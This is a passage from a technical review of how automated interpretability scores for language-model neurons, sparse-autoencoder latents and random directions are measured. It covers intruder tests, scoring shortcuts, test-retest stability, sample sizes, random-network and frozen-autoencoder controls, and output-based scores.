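Paulo and Belrose made a closer comparison by giving people and language models the same intruder test. They did the human part themselves, on 56 latents from the small language model SmolLM2 135M. They found the intruder 65% of the time, and 78% when the passages came from the top tenth of the activation range. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time, so the 65% figure implies that they knew the answer on about 56% of trials. They scored above 80% on a third of the latents and below 30% on one in seven.

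Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores for the same latents had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the human scores and were mostly lower. Paulo and Belrose find it reassuring that the scores were lower, since this suggests that the model wasn't relying on convoluted patterns that people can't see. Another version of the method replaces the judge with a small model that measures the similarity of passages, and its scores had a correlation of only 0.48 with the human scores. Paulo and Belrose suspect that it gives too little weight to the active tokens.

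The correlations in both papers are for latents. As with image similarity and simulation, they don't show that the tests are equally fair to neurons and random directions.

### Right answers without reading the explanation

Chen examined fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia for 500 latents from GPT-2 small. The language models that had scored these tests had an average balanced accuracy of 0.838. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of activating passages that the scorer accepts and the share of non-activating passages that it rejects. A rule that accepted a passage whenever its middle token was marked, ignoring the explanation and the text, reached 0.979.

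The rule works because activating passages usually peak on their middle token, as described earlier, so that token is almost always marked, whereas in non-activating passages it almost never is. Neuronpedia hadn't stored the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the scoring code, inferring which version Neuronpedia had used. If that inference is wrong, the marks in the non-activating passages could be in different places. When Chen placed those marks at random instead, the rule's accuracy fell to 0.880, and it beat the stored scorers in 523 of 1,001 runs, which is not clearly more than half.

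A second rule, which uses only the number of marks and not their positions, reached 0.969. In activating passages, the code marks only tokens with at least 30% of the strongest activation, but it bases the number of marks in non-activating passages on the count of all active tokens. So non-activating passages get 3.6 marks on average, compared with 1.9 in activating ones.

The scorers may not have used these clues. Chen looked for passages in which the middle-token rule gives the wrong answer and found, for each of three scorers, 11 activating passages without a mark in the middle and five non-activating passages with one. The scorers accepted nine or ten of the 11 and rejected all five, so they showed no sign of following the rule, although 16 passages per scorer is a very small sample. Scorers also tended to do better on latents for which the mark-counting rule worked well, with a rank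 correlation of about 0.3. They may have noticed the number of marks, or the same latents may just be easy for both the scorers and the rule.

The Gemma comparison provides further evidence against the use of such clues, if its passages contained them. A scorer that relied on the marks alone would do well with any explanation, but the median fuzzing score with random explanations was 0.51.

The mark count could still affect a comparison between kinds of unit, because it would be a stronger clue for neurons and random directions than for sparse latents. Neurons and random directions tend to have many weak activations, which raise the number of marks in non-activating passages but not in activating ones. Chen suggests drawing the marks for non-activating passages from the same distribution as those for activating ones. This would remove both clues, but Chen hasn't tested it.

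### What happens when the test is repeated

A score is of little use for judging a single latent if repeating the test gives a very different answer. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, tested this for simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity, using latents from Pythia-160M and from Apertus-8B, a Swiss multilingual model. They measured stability with the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variance in scores that comes from lasting differences between latents:

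ICC = σ²_between / (σ²_between + σ²_within)

Suppose the latents' long-run average scores have a standard deviation of 0.05, while repeated scores for the same latent have a standard deviation of 0.10. The ICC is then 0.0025/(0.0025 + 0.01) = 0.20. Van der Ben and colleagues call anything below 0.50 poor. An ICC of 1 would mean that each latent got the same score every time it was scored. Estimates can fall slightly below zero when a latent's repeated scores differ more than chance would suggest.

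They changed one part of the procedure at a time, using four collections of text (two of general web text, one of Wikipedia and one of computer code), five random draws of example passages, two explainers, and three paraphrases of each explanation. Each draw took ten of the 100 passages that activated a latent most. In each cell, the first figure is for Pythia and the second for Apertus.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
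|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text collection | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Draw of passages | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

A latent for legal language may really be harder to interpret in computer code, so the low values for different text collections aren't necessarily a fault. The low values for different draws are harder to justify. The explanations usually changed little between draws, so most of the instability probably comes from the passages used for scoring. For one Pythia latent, all five draws produced nearly identical explanations and a detection score of 0.65, but the simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73.

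Van der Ben and colleagues also compared three types of autoencoder and split the variance in scores between these four choices and the autoencoder design. For simulation on Pythia, the draw accounted for 50%, the text collection for 38% and the autoencoder design for 2%. Together, the four choices accounted for more of the variance than the design did on every score and in both models. They conclude that if two papers used different procedures, researchers can't reliably attribute a difference in their scores to the autoencoders.

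This comparison is between four sources of variance and one, and researchers can hold the largest sources, text collection and draw, fixed or average over them. The shares add up to about 100% but leave out lasting differences between latents, so they aren't shares of all the variance in scores. For detection on Apertus, the design accounted for 15%, more than the explainer (9%) or the wording (13%).

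Fuzzing's ICCs may be low because nearly all latents score close to chance, which leaves few lasting differences to detect, and even a little noise would outweigh them. The average fuzzing score on Pythia was only about 0.54 in each draw, with a standard deviation of about 0.05. The simulation results may not apply to other studies, because the published prompt specifies one number per text, although van der Ben and colleagues describe the score as token by token.

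### Unstable units and stable averages

A low ICC makes it hard to say which latents are interpretable, but the average score over many latents can still be reliable. In the invented example with an ICC of 0.20, a single score has a 95% margin of about 0.20 around that latent's long-run average. The total standard deviation is √0.0125 = 0.11, so the average over 250 latents has a 95% margin of 0.014. The choice of passages raises some latents' scores and lowers others', and these errors mostly cancel in the average.

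Errors cancel in the average only if each latent's error is independent of the others. On Pythia, the average detection score stayed between 0.611 and 0.629 across the five draws, and the average fuzzing score between 0.534 and 0.543. But the average simulation score ranged from −0.124 to 0.522, and the average purity from 0.302 to 0.623. With 239 latents, independent errors would normally move the average simulation score by only about 0.02, so something must have affected most of the latents in a draw together, though it is unclear what.

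These shifts also lower the ICC, because they change every latent's score between draws. For simulation, shifts of this size would reduce the ICC to about 0.5 even if the latents always kept the same order. It was −0.02, so the order must have changed a lot too. For simulation, detection and purity, the ten highest-scoring latents in one draw overlapped with the top ten in another about as much as expected by chance, or less.

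This suggests that comparing neurons and random directions by their average detection or fuzzing scores is reasonable even when the scores of individual units are unstable. Differences between the kinds of unit can also be larger than those between autoencoder designs. Van der Ben and colleagues found differences of at most 0.44 standard deviations between any two designs on Pythia. In Gemma, the fuzzing gap was about 0.7 standard deviations between neurons and random latents, and over one between neurons and the best latents.

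Scoring neurons in one of the Pythia draws and random directions in another could have produced a large gap in simulation scores, favoring either kind, because of the shift between draws. Scoring both in the same run removes any shift that affects them equally, but not one that affects sparse units more than dense ones. Van der Ben and colleagues tested only latents, so their data can't show whether the scores of neurons and random directions shift by the same amount.

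Comparing scores across papers is even riskier. Learned latents in Pythia averaged between 0.53 and 0.57 on fuzzing, about the same as random latents in the Gemma comparison. The two studies used different models, scorers, passages and scoring methods, so the similar averages don't show that Pythia's latents are no better than random ones.

Claims about individual units need much more caution than claims about averages. With an ICC of 0.20, a unit that scores three standard deviations above average should, on average, score only 0.6 standard deviations above it when tested again. A count of neurons above some high cut-off will therefore include many that scored well by chance. Comparing the best neuron with the best random direction has the same problem, and favours whichever group is larger or noisier.

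Zhang and Wang find that the latents responsible for the largest share of a layer's activation are systematically less interpretable than the rest. Even a reliable average can therefore overstate how interpretable these latents are if it counts every latent equally.

### How many units to score

The number of units needed depends on the size of the difference and the spread of the scores. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ between two averages, with a two-sided test at the 5% level, a study needs about

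n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² σ²/δ² ≈ 15.7 σ²/δ²

units of each kind, where σ is the standard deviation of the scores within each kind. The table assumes standard deviations of 0.10 for fuzzing and 0.30 for simulation. These are rough guesses based on the Gemma and Pythia results above, and the formula also assumes that neurons and random directions have the same spread.

| Score | Assumed standard deviation | True difference | Units of each kind |
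|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.10 | 0.05 | 63 |
| Fuzzing | 0.10 | 0.02 | 393 |
| Simulation | 0.30 | 0.10 | 142 |
| Simulation | 0.30 | 0.05 | 566 |

If the spread were twice as large as assumed, a study would need four times as many units. A small pilot with both kinds of unit would give a better estimate of the spread.

As in the human experiments, scoring more units is more efficient than scoring the same ones repeatedly. With an ICC of 0.20, averaging five scores per unit reduces the variance to 0.20 + 0.80/5 = 36% of that with one score. Detecting a fuzzing difference of 0.02 would then take 142 units of each kind instead of 393, but the number of scores per kind would rise from 393 to 710.

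Repeated draws are still useful for detecting shifts that affect many units at once, because adding more units to a single draw cannot average out such shifts. A study with 400 neurons and 400 random directions could divide each group into five batches of 80 and use a new draw for each pair of batches, which would take no more scoring than a single draw. If neurons scored higher by a similar amount in all five draws, a shift in one draw could not explain their advantage.

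## Random networks and randomly fixed dictionaries as controls

A sparse autoencoder's latents can score well for reasons unrelated to what the network learned. One is that text already has patterns. The word "small" recurs, for instance, and even an untrained network gives it the same input vector each time. Another is that keeping only the strongest few latents on each token makes their activity easier to describe. To separate these causes from learning, researchers replace part of the system with random numbers and repeat the scoring.

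They can randomise the network's weights and fit an autoencoder to its activations as usual. If the scores stay high, they did not depend on training the network. Alternatively, they can keep the trained network and fix the directions at random. If the scores stay high in that case, they did not depend on fitting the directions, though the trained network may still have organised the activations. Here are some invented scores:

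| Network | Directions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Learned | 0.90 |
| Random | Learned | 0.85 |
| Trained | Random | 0.60 |

In this example, fitting the directions adds 0.30 and training the network adds only 0.05. If the last two scores were swapped, almost any direction in the trained network would be interpretable, but training the network would matter a lot.

### Autoencoders trained on random networks

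Heap and colleagues tested random networks in a paper first called *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* and later *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained autoencoders on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used five versions of each model, which differed in their weights and token embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the network's input).

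| Version | Weights | Token embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Re-randomised with embeddings | Random, with each matrix's original mean and variance | Random, in the same way |
| Re-randomised without embeddings | Random, in the same way | Trained |
| Step 0 | As they were before training | As they were before training |
| Control | Trained | A new random vector each time a token occurs |

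The autoencoders had 64 latents for each coordinate of the stream and kept 32 active on each token. Llama 3.1 70B explained 100 latents from each autoencoder and scored the explanations by fuzzing and detection. In the largest model, the fuzzing scores of the trained version and the three random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. In the smaller models, latents from random networks scored lower than those from trained networks, and the gap narrowed as model size increased.

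The control scores low even though it uses the trained weights, so those weights alone are not enough for a high score. In all the high-scoring versions, each token always enters the network as the same vector. However, the weights were not trained on random embeddings, so the control doesn't show that the trained weights contribute nothing on ordinary text.

A rough calculation shows how an autoencoder could find a clear pattern in a random network. Suppose every token has a random embedding of length 1, and a direction points along the embedding of "small". Its activation is 1 on "small" and typically about 1/√d in size on any other token, where d is the width of the stream. Among 50,000 other tokens, the highest activation would be about 0.36 for d = 128, 0.18 for d = 512 (the width of Pythia-70M) and 0.07 for d = 4,096 (the width of Pythia-6.9B). A threshold of 0.5 would therefore separate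 "small" from every other token, even though the network has learned nothing. The random layers add noise to the embedding, but a wider stream can tolerate more of it because the gap between "small" and the other tokens is larger. This may be one reason why larger random networks scored better.

Random layers can also preserve sparse patterns in their input. Suppose an input is x = Dz + ε, where z is a long list of feature values that are mostly zero, D maps each feature to a direction, and ε is noise. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z + Wε, which contains the same sparse features along new directions. Heap and colleagues found signs that random networks with a ReLU also create sparsity. When they passed Gaussian noise through a small random network, an autoencoder could represent the outputs almost as sparsely as when the inputs were built from sparse features. They did not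 determine which effect matters more in random transformers.

The scores also barely changed after a large change to the autoencoder itself. On Pythia-1B, autoencoders with only two latents per coordinate and four active per token reconstructed the activations clearly worse than the standard ones, but their latents scored about as well. Some faults did lower the scores, since an autoencoder trained on just 1 million tokens scored much worse in later layers.

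### Single words and broader patterns

Latents with similar scores can respond to very different things. For each latent, Heap and colleagues took the strongest examples and calculated the share pᵢ of the total activation that fell on each distinct token i. They then computed the entropy of these shares:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

With logarithms to base 2, a latent active only on the token "small" has an entropy of 0, and one whose activation is spread evenly over eight tokens has an entropy of 3. Entropy rose from early to late layers in trained networks. It was generally lower in random networks, where the latents did not become more complex with depth.

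The paper also shows a few latents sampled at random from Pythia-6.9B. For each of the nine from random versions of the model, the top examples share a single token, such as "papers", "tasks" or "Stark". The trained model also has latents like this, including one for "Security", but another responds to "Development" and "Authority" in the names of economic development bodies.

Defenders of sparse autoencoders have replied that the scores are similar because of single-token latents, which are the easiest to explain because they respond to one word. The data partly support this. In random networks, latents with higher entropy, which respond to a wider range of words, tended to have lower fuzzing scores. The relationship was weaker in the trained network, where some high-entropy latents also scored high because the many words they respond to fit one explanation. These latents can't be seen in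 the average score. Heap and colleagues don't rule out that autoencoders find something extra in trained networks, but they claim that average scores don't reliably show it.

This defends the autoencoders well, but not the score. If a set of latents that detect single words and a set that detect broader patterns have about the same average score, a high average is poor evidence that a researcher has found latents that detect broader patterns.

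Even single-token latents did not always get good explanations. The explanation for the "Stark" latent described nouns for people or things "possessing or having authority over something", from which no one would guess the word "Stark". So the ease of explaining single words may not fully account for the random networks' scores.

Researchers could report how much an explanation improves on the lookup table that Bills and colleagues used as a baseline. The table predicts a unit's activation from the token alone, so it would do almost perfectly on a latent for "small" and much worse on one that depends on context. Researchers could also include test passages that contain a latent's usual token but don't activate it, which would make the test harder for explanations that only name the token.

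### Why an earlier experiment gave a different answer

Bricken and colleagues had already tried a random network in 2023, with a result more favourable to autoencoders. They shuffled the entries within each weight matrix of their one-layer model, which keeps the individual weights but destroys their arrangement. They then trained an autoencoder on the shuffled model's MLP activations.

Many of its latents responded to single tokens, such as "span", "file" and "nature". Others responded to seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts, such as computer code, and Bricken and colleagues could not find convincing interpretations for them. Latents from the shuffled model also scored worse than those from the trained one. The researchers concluded that training gives the activations a richer structure than the distribution of tokens does.

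The two experiments agree fairly well about what the latents respond to. Their main disagreement is about whether scores differ between trained and random networks. Heap and colleagues suggest that model size may explain this disagreement, since they also found lower scores for random networks among their smaller models. The one-layer model was even smaller, with 128 coordinates in its residual stream.

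The scoring also differed. Jermyn rated by hand and gave points for how well the predicted tokens fitted an interpretation. A latent in a shuffled network has an arbitrary effect on the predicted tokens, so it would lose most of those points whatever activated it. He also gave higher ratings to specific interpretations and took weak activations into account, whereas in fuzzing a vague explanation may be enough for a good score.

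The autoencoders also take their inputs from different parts of the network. The residual stream carries each token's embedding forward by addition, whereas an MLP's hidden layer transforms the embedding with weights and a nonlinearity. Single words could therefore be easier to recover in Heap and colleagues' experiment, which used the residual stream. Running the fuzzing test on the shuffled one-layer model would show how much of the disagreement comes from the scoring.

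Neither experiment compared neurons with random directions. Klindt and colleagues' result for untrained vision networks likewise suggests that some of the advantage of learned directions doesn't require training the network.

### Three ways to restrict an autoencoder

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained network and restricted either the autoencoder's encoder, which determines when latents are active, or its decoder, which builds the reconstruction. They tested three restricted versions:

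- Frozen decoder: the decoder directions start at random and never change, while the encoder learns freely.
- Soft-frozen decoder: the decoder directions start at random and can move, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. The encoder learns freely.
- Frozen encoder: the encoder directions start at random and never change, while the thresholds and the decoder learn.

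The main experiments used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, whose residual stream has 2,304 coordinates. Each autoencoder had 73,728 latents, with about 160 active per token in the results below. Explained variance is the share of the activations' variance that the autoencoder reconstructs. In the probing test, researchers pick the latent that best separates two groups of text, such as positive and negative reviews, and train a simple classifier on that latent alone. Guessing scores 0.50. The figures are averages over three runs.

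| Version | Explained variance | Probing accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 |

The frozen decoder here has covariance-matched directions, and the other versions started from isotropic ones.

Korznikov and colleagues say that their baselines match fully trained autoencoders, citing baseline scores of 0.79 against 0.85 for reconstruction and 0.69 against 0.72 for probing. But the 0.79 comes from the soft-frozen decoder and the 0.69 from the frozen decoder, so no single baseline does this well on both. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama 3 8B, fully trained autoencoders explained significantly more variance than the baselines in all 30 comparisons and had significantly better probing accuracy in 21 of them. The other nine probing comparisons are weak evidence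 of a match because each version was run only three times.

The frozen encoder's probing accuracy still keeps about 62% of full training's advantage over guessing, even though the encoder's directions are random. Among 73,728 random directions, some will separate almost any two groups of text by luck. Kearney's comparison of sets of different sizes had the same problem.

Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that an autoencoder has found the right directions either. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. Three of the four types of autoencoder they tried explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the directions; one found only three. The fourth type found 99.9%, so the activations contained enough information to recover them. When some directions were active much more often than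 others, the first three types found 7–9% of all the directions and the fourth found 43%, mostly the common ones.

### How much a soft-frozen decoder can learn

For the interpretability score, GPT-4o-mini described each latent from up to 15 of the text sequences that activated it most. It was then given 100 new sequences, half of which activated the latent, and judged which ones did. This is a form of detection, and guessing would score 0.50. Over 200 latents, the fully trained version averaged 0.90 and the soft-frozen version averaged 0.88 (0.87 in the paper's abstract). If the scores within each version had a standard deviation of 0.1, the difference would have a 95% margin of error of about 0.02, so a single run can't show whether the gap is real.

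Korznikov and colleagues take the similar scores as a sign that latents can be highly interpretable even when their directions stay close to random. But a cosine of 0.8 leaves a lot of room for learning. A decoder direction d at the limit can be written as

d = 0.8r + 0.6v

where r is its random starting direction and v is any direction perpendicular to r. Training can choose v. Let f be the direction of some feature the network uses. In 2,304 dimensions, r and f typically have a cosine of about 1/√2,304 = 0.02. If v points as nearly as possible along f, the cosine between d and f rises to about 0.6, roughly 29 times the typical value for unrelated directions. The angle between them falls from about 90 degrees to about 53.

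A component of 0.6 is enough to detect a feature clearly. In the earlier example of a neuron that fires at 10 on cats, a random direction picked up only 0.22, against background noise of about 1. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the neuron would pick up 6.

Korznikov and colleagues support their interpretation by showing that the chance of any of the 73,728 starting directions having a cosine of at least 0.8 with a feature chosen in advance is less than 10⁻³¹⁵. So probably no soft-frozen decoder direction can point exactly along that feature. Many of them could still turn substantially towards it, though, so the argument doesn't show that the directions can learn only tiny adjustments.

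They also tried stricter minimum cosines of 0.90 and 0.95, which limit the learned component to at most 0.44 and 0.31. Probing accuracy fell only slightly, from 0.659 to 0.639 and 0.637, while explained variance fell from 0.785 to 0.734 and 0.691. Even 0.31 is about 15 times the typical cosine between unrelated directions, so these versions are still far from random. This comparison doesn't include interpretability scores.

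Ordinary training may not move the decoder much further than the soft-frozen limit allows. In one fully trained autoencoder, the decoder directions still had cosines of around 0.8 with their starting directions after 10% of training. By then the autoencoder already explained 82% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end. Korznikov and colleagues see this as evidence that autoencoders succeed through small adjustments to random directions. But it also means that the soft-frozen version allows about as much movement as ordinary training needed to reach 82%.

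A more basic problem is that the interpretability score depends only on when a latent is active, which the encoder and threshold determine. The soft-frozen version restricts only the decoder, so its encoder could learn to respond to French text, for example, even if the decoder direction had little to do with French. The score of 0.88 therefore measures how interpretable the learned activation patterns are, and the same applies to the score for the version with a completely frozen decoder.

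### The closest version to a random direction

The frozen encoder comes closest to a plain random direction. Its latents are essentially the thresholded random directions described earlier, except that training adjusts the thresholds.

About 30% of frozen-encoder latents scored above 0.7. A scorer that guessed on 100 test sequences would average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.05, so fewer than one latent in 10,000 would score that high by chance. Many of these random directions therefore have a pattern that a language model can describe and recognise. But frozen-encoder latents, the version that best represents random directions, still did much worse than fully trained latents, which averaged 0.90. The paper's headline comparison therefore doesn't apply to random directions.

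The 30% is surprisingly high compared with the Gemma 2 9B result in the previous section, where random latents had a median detection score of 0.54. If those scores had a standard deviation of 0.07, like the fuzzing scores, only about 1% of the random latents would have scored above 0.7. The frozen-encoder latents were active about six times as often on average, so greater sparsity can't explain the difference. The learned thresholds might have helped by restricting some latents to a few distinctive kinds of text. The studies also used different models, explainers and test passages. Rescoring the latents with thresholds set so that each is active on the same share of tokens would show how much the learned thresholds contribute.

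Korznikov and colleagues tested something even closer to plain random directions in a small experiment on CLIP. They compared trained autoencoders with ones whose weights were all random by looking at photographs from different parts of each latent's activation range, but they gave no scores. Some trained latents in two of the four layers showed clearer concepts than the random ones, while many in the other two layers were ambiguous. They also chose only latents that were active on fewer than 0.1% of inputs, and few random directions are active so rarely.

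None of these experiments scored neurons, but the frozen-encoder result still matters for any count of interpretable neurons, because a similar count for random directions could be well above zero. If 40% of a layer's neurons and 30% of random directions scored above 0.7 on the same test, the 40% alone would greatly overstate how much the neuron basis contributes to interpretability.

Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of current evaluation methods, not of sparse autoencoders. They recommend training all three restricted versions alongside any new autoencoder and comparing the gaps on each measure separately. The frozen encoder is the most useful of the three for questions about the directions themselves.

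### Scoring the baseline again for each measure

A change of measure can raise the scores of real and random vectors together. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found an example when they compared two ways of translating vectors into words. The older method, the logit lens, multiplies a residual stream vector by the matrix the model uses to produce its output, and lists the tokens with the highest values. Their tuned lens first applies a transformation learned for that layer, to correct for differences between layers.

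They applied both lenses to vectors taken from the weights of a small Pythia model. They scored each vector's interpretability as the average similarity between its top tokens, measured with a separate text encoder. For a baseline, they shuffled the entries of each weight matrix and scored the resulting vectors the same way. Two of the sets of vectors were the MLP neurons' input weights, which determine what a neuron responds to, and their output weights, which the neuron adds to the residual stream when it is active.

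| Neurons' weights | Lens | Real | Shuffled | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Logit | 0.086 | 0.069 | 0.018 |
| Input | Tuned | 0.156 | 0.126 | 0.030 |
| Output | Logit | 0.080 | 0.069 | 0.011 |
| Output | Tuned | 0.163 | 0.153 | 0.010 |

The score for the neurons' output weights roughly doubled with the tuned lens, but the score for shuffled weights rose by the same amount, so the neurons' advantage stayed at about 0.01. If Belrose and colleagues had reported only the real weights, readers could have concluded that the new lens made neurons far easier to interpret. For input weights, the advantage grew, though much less than the raw score.

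In Belrose and colleagues' figures, the tuned lens increased the gap between real and random vectors for five of the eight kinds of vector tested and slightly decreased it for the other three, though they say the increase was consistent. In one set of attention weights, most vectors were no more interpretable than random ones. A minority with very high scores accounted for the difference, which they could see because they looked at the distribution of scores as well as the averages.

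The shuffled weights scored about 0.12 to 0.15 with the tuned lens, higher than most of the real weights had scored with the logit lens. Comparing neurons scored with one measure to random directions scored with another could therefore reverse their ranking. Changing the explainer, the scorer or the scoring text carries the same risk, so researchers need to rescore the random directions after each change.

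## Scores based on a direction's effect on the output

The automated scores described so far mostly test whether someone can tell when a direction is active. An explanation can pass this test without describing how the direction affects the output. Suppose two neurons both fire at 5 on text about dogs and at 0 on everything else, and the next layer computes a score for the word "bark" by doubling neuron 1 and ignoring neuron 2. The explanation "dogs" predicts both neurons perfectly. But on text about dogs, setting neuron 1 to zero lowers the score for "bark" by 10, while setting neuron 2 to zero doesn't change it.

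A unit can also respond to one thing and promote another. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a unit that is active mainly in text about business and competition but makes the model more likely to write "war". Phrases such as "bidding war" and "trade war" connect the two. A latent can behave this way because its encoder and decoder can point in different directions, and the same is true of an MLP neuron's input and output weights. A plain random direction has one vector for both input and output.

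The size of a direction's effect on the output is separate from whether anyone can describe that effect. For example, when Colin and colleagues removed units to check their importance, they measured only the size of the effect.

### Replacing a neuron with its simulation

Bills and colleagues' ablation score lets the simulator stand in for the neuron. They run the model on a text, replace the neuron's activation on every token with the simulated one, and measure how much the model's next-token predictions change. Atkinson and Feucht give the formula:

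1 − E[AvgJSD(m(x, n = s(x)) ‖ m(x))] / E[AvgJSD(m(x, n = μ) ‖ m(x))]

Here m(x) is the model's normal output on text x, m(x, n = s(x)) is its output with the simulated activations, and m(x, n = μ) is its output with the neuron fixed at its average activation μ. AvgJSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between two output probability distributions, averaged over the positions in the text, and it is zero when the distributions are identical at every position. E is the average over texts. A perfect simulation scores 1, and one that does no better than fixing the neuron at its average scores 0. If fixing the neuron at its average gives a divergence of 0.010 and the simulation gives 0.004, the score is 0.6.

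The formula also shows why correlation can be a reasonable substitute. For small changes, the divergence grows roughly with the square of the error in the activation. If the output is equally sensitive to the neuron on every token, the score is then about

1 − Σ(aₜ − sₜ)² / Σ(aₜ − μ)²

If the simulated activations are on the best-fitting scale, the ablation score should be about the square of the simulation score, so a simulation score of 0.8 would correspond to an ablation score of about 0.64. This relationship may not hold if the simulator's scale is wrong, or if the neuron affects the output much more on some tokens than on others.

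A neuron can have a high ablation score even if it has little effect on the output. When the effect is tiny, both divergences are tiny, but their ratio can still give a score of 0.9. For neuron 2 in the example above, the ratio is 0/0, so the score is undefined. Researchers could address this by reporting the divergence in the denominator alongside the score.

*Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* applies the idea to image classifiers, using SigLIP, a model that compares images with text, as the simulator. The paper reports ablation scores more than three times as high as those of earlier explanations. EleutherAI adapted the idea to latents in Gemma 2 9B, asking how many active latents a simulator must identify correctly to preserve the model's predictions. An autoencoder's reconstruction errors already change those predictions, so EleutherAI treated the predictions made with the reconstruction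 in place as the best possible result.

The same procedure would work for a random direction u. Adding (s − u·h)u to the activation vector h replaces the activation along u with a simulated value s and leaves everything perpendicular to u unchanged.

### Testing confident explanations by observation and intervention

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues tested some of Bills and colleagues' best explanations, sampling 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons in GPT-2 XL whose explanations scored at least 0.8. For each neuron, GPT-3.5 wrote sentences containing words or phrases that fit the explanation. They also searched a large body of text for phrases that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether those phrases fit the explanation.

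On average, neurons were active on 64% of the phrases that fit their explanations, and 50% of the phrases that activated them fit the explanations. The combined F1 score was 0.56, compared with 0.00 when the researchers paired explanations with random neurons. One neuron explained as "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not "Thursday", and was also active in a sentence about the Declaration of Independence. The test counts any activation above zero, so some of the errors may come from weak activations that the explanations were not meant to cover.

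Huang and colleagues also trained a linear classifier on several neurons at once. F1 rose to 0.73 with the 16 neurons whose explanations were closest in meaning to the explanation being tested, and was 0.69 with 16 random neurons from a layer. A weighted sum of a few arbitrary neurons can therefore detect a typical concept almost as well as neurons chosen for it, so finding a direction that detects a concept well is only weak evidence that the model uses that direction.

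To test whether the model uses a neuron's information about a concept, the researchers gave it tasks that depend on that concept. For example, the model should complete "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. The researchers ran the model on "The year after 2000 is", recorded a neuron's activation, and inserted that value while the model processed the 2023 prompt. If the neuron encodes the year, the answer should change to 2001. The score is the share of such swaps that produce the expected answer.

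They swapped groups of neurons in tasks covering numbers, verbs, times and places. They chose the neurons at random, by GPT-4's confidence that the explanation fit, or by how well the neurons' activations tracked the relevant words. The neurons that tracked the words had by far the strongest effects. Those chosen by explanation did about as well as random neurons on every task except numbers, so the explanations would have been little help in deciding which neurons to edit.

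No single neuron changed the model's answer in any task. In the first layer, getting 80% of the effect took the best 20% of neurons, or 1,280 of 6,400. Changing the answer is a demanding test, though, because a neuron could make 2001 considerably more likely without making it the most likely answer. Arora and colleagues later controlled verb number with around a hundred neurons, which suggests that much smaller groups can matter if researchers choose them well.

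These results count against the explanations more than against the neuron basis. Huang and colleagues used random neurons as their control, so their results don't show whether swapping activations along random directions would have worked any better.

### Describing the effect of a push

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, push the model's activations along a direction and ask whether a description captures how its writing changes. The model continues a set of prompts with and without the push. A scorer then reads each continuation and assigns a probability to the explanation z, for example "reputation". Their intervention score is

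S = average of [log p(z | text with the push) − log p(z | text without it)]

If the scorer gives "reputation" a probability of 0.02 after the altered text and 0.001 after the normal text, the difference in log probability is log 20, or about 3.0.

For each latent, the researchers took 40 passages that activate it and cut each off at the first active token. Llama 3.1 8B wrote the explanation from ten of these passages and the tokens that the push made more likely. They used the other 30 passages for scoring, with continuations of up to eight tokens.

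They compared pushes of equal strength, measured by the average KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the push. KL divergence is another measure of how much two probability distributions differ. As controls, they used the isotropic random directions from their fuzzing comparison, and they also shuffled explanations between latents.

In layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, learned latents scored higher than random directions, especially with stronger pushes. Real explanations also scored higher than shuffled ones. Latents scored higher in later layers, probably because those layers are closer to the output, but random directions had uninterpretable effects even in those layers.

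A rough calculation suggests why. Close to the output, pushing along u changes each token's score in proportion to the dot product of u with that token's output vector. For a random u and 250,000 tokens with output vectors of equal length, the ten largest changes are all at least about 3.9 standard deviations above average. If the top token is 4.5 standard deviations above average, a related word whose vector has a cosine of 0.5 with the top token's would typically be 2.25 above, with only about a 3% chance of reaching the top ten. The chance is about 60% for a near-duplicate with a cosine of 0.9, perhaps the same word with a capital letter. So a random direction might promote several spellings of one word but would seldom promote a whole theme.

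### Whether output scores separate what input scores miss

Fuzzing and detection, which are input scores, had already distinguished learned latents from random ones in Gemma. The intervention results rank the two groups in the same order, so they don't show that output scores can detect a difference that input scores miss.

The scores differ more for individual latents. Fuzzing and intervention scores had a slight negative correlation, and many latents with poor fuzzing scores had effects that were easy to describe. One latent in layer 32 made the model write words associated with reputation, but its detection score was only 0.6 because the text that activated it had no simple description.

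Output scores should be most useful for latents like those in Korznikov and colleagues' frozen-decoder autoencoders, which can do well on input tests even though their decoder directions are random. If the result from Gemma carries over, these latents should do badly on intervention scoring, which pushes along those directions. Soft-frozen decoders still learn a good deal, so their scores are harder to predict.

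### Descriptions based on outputs

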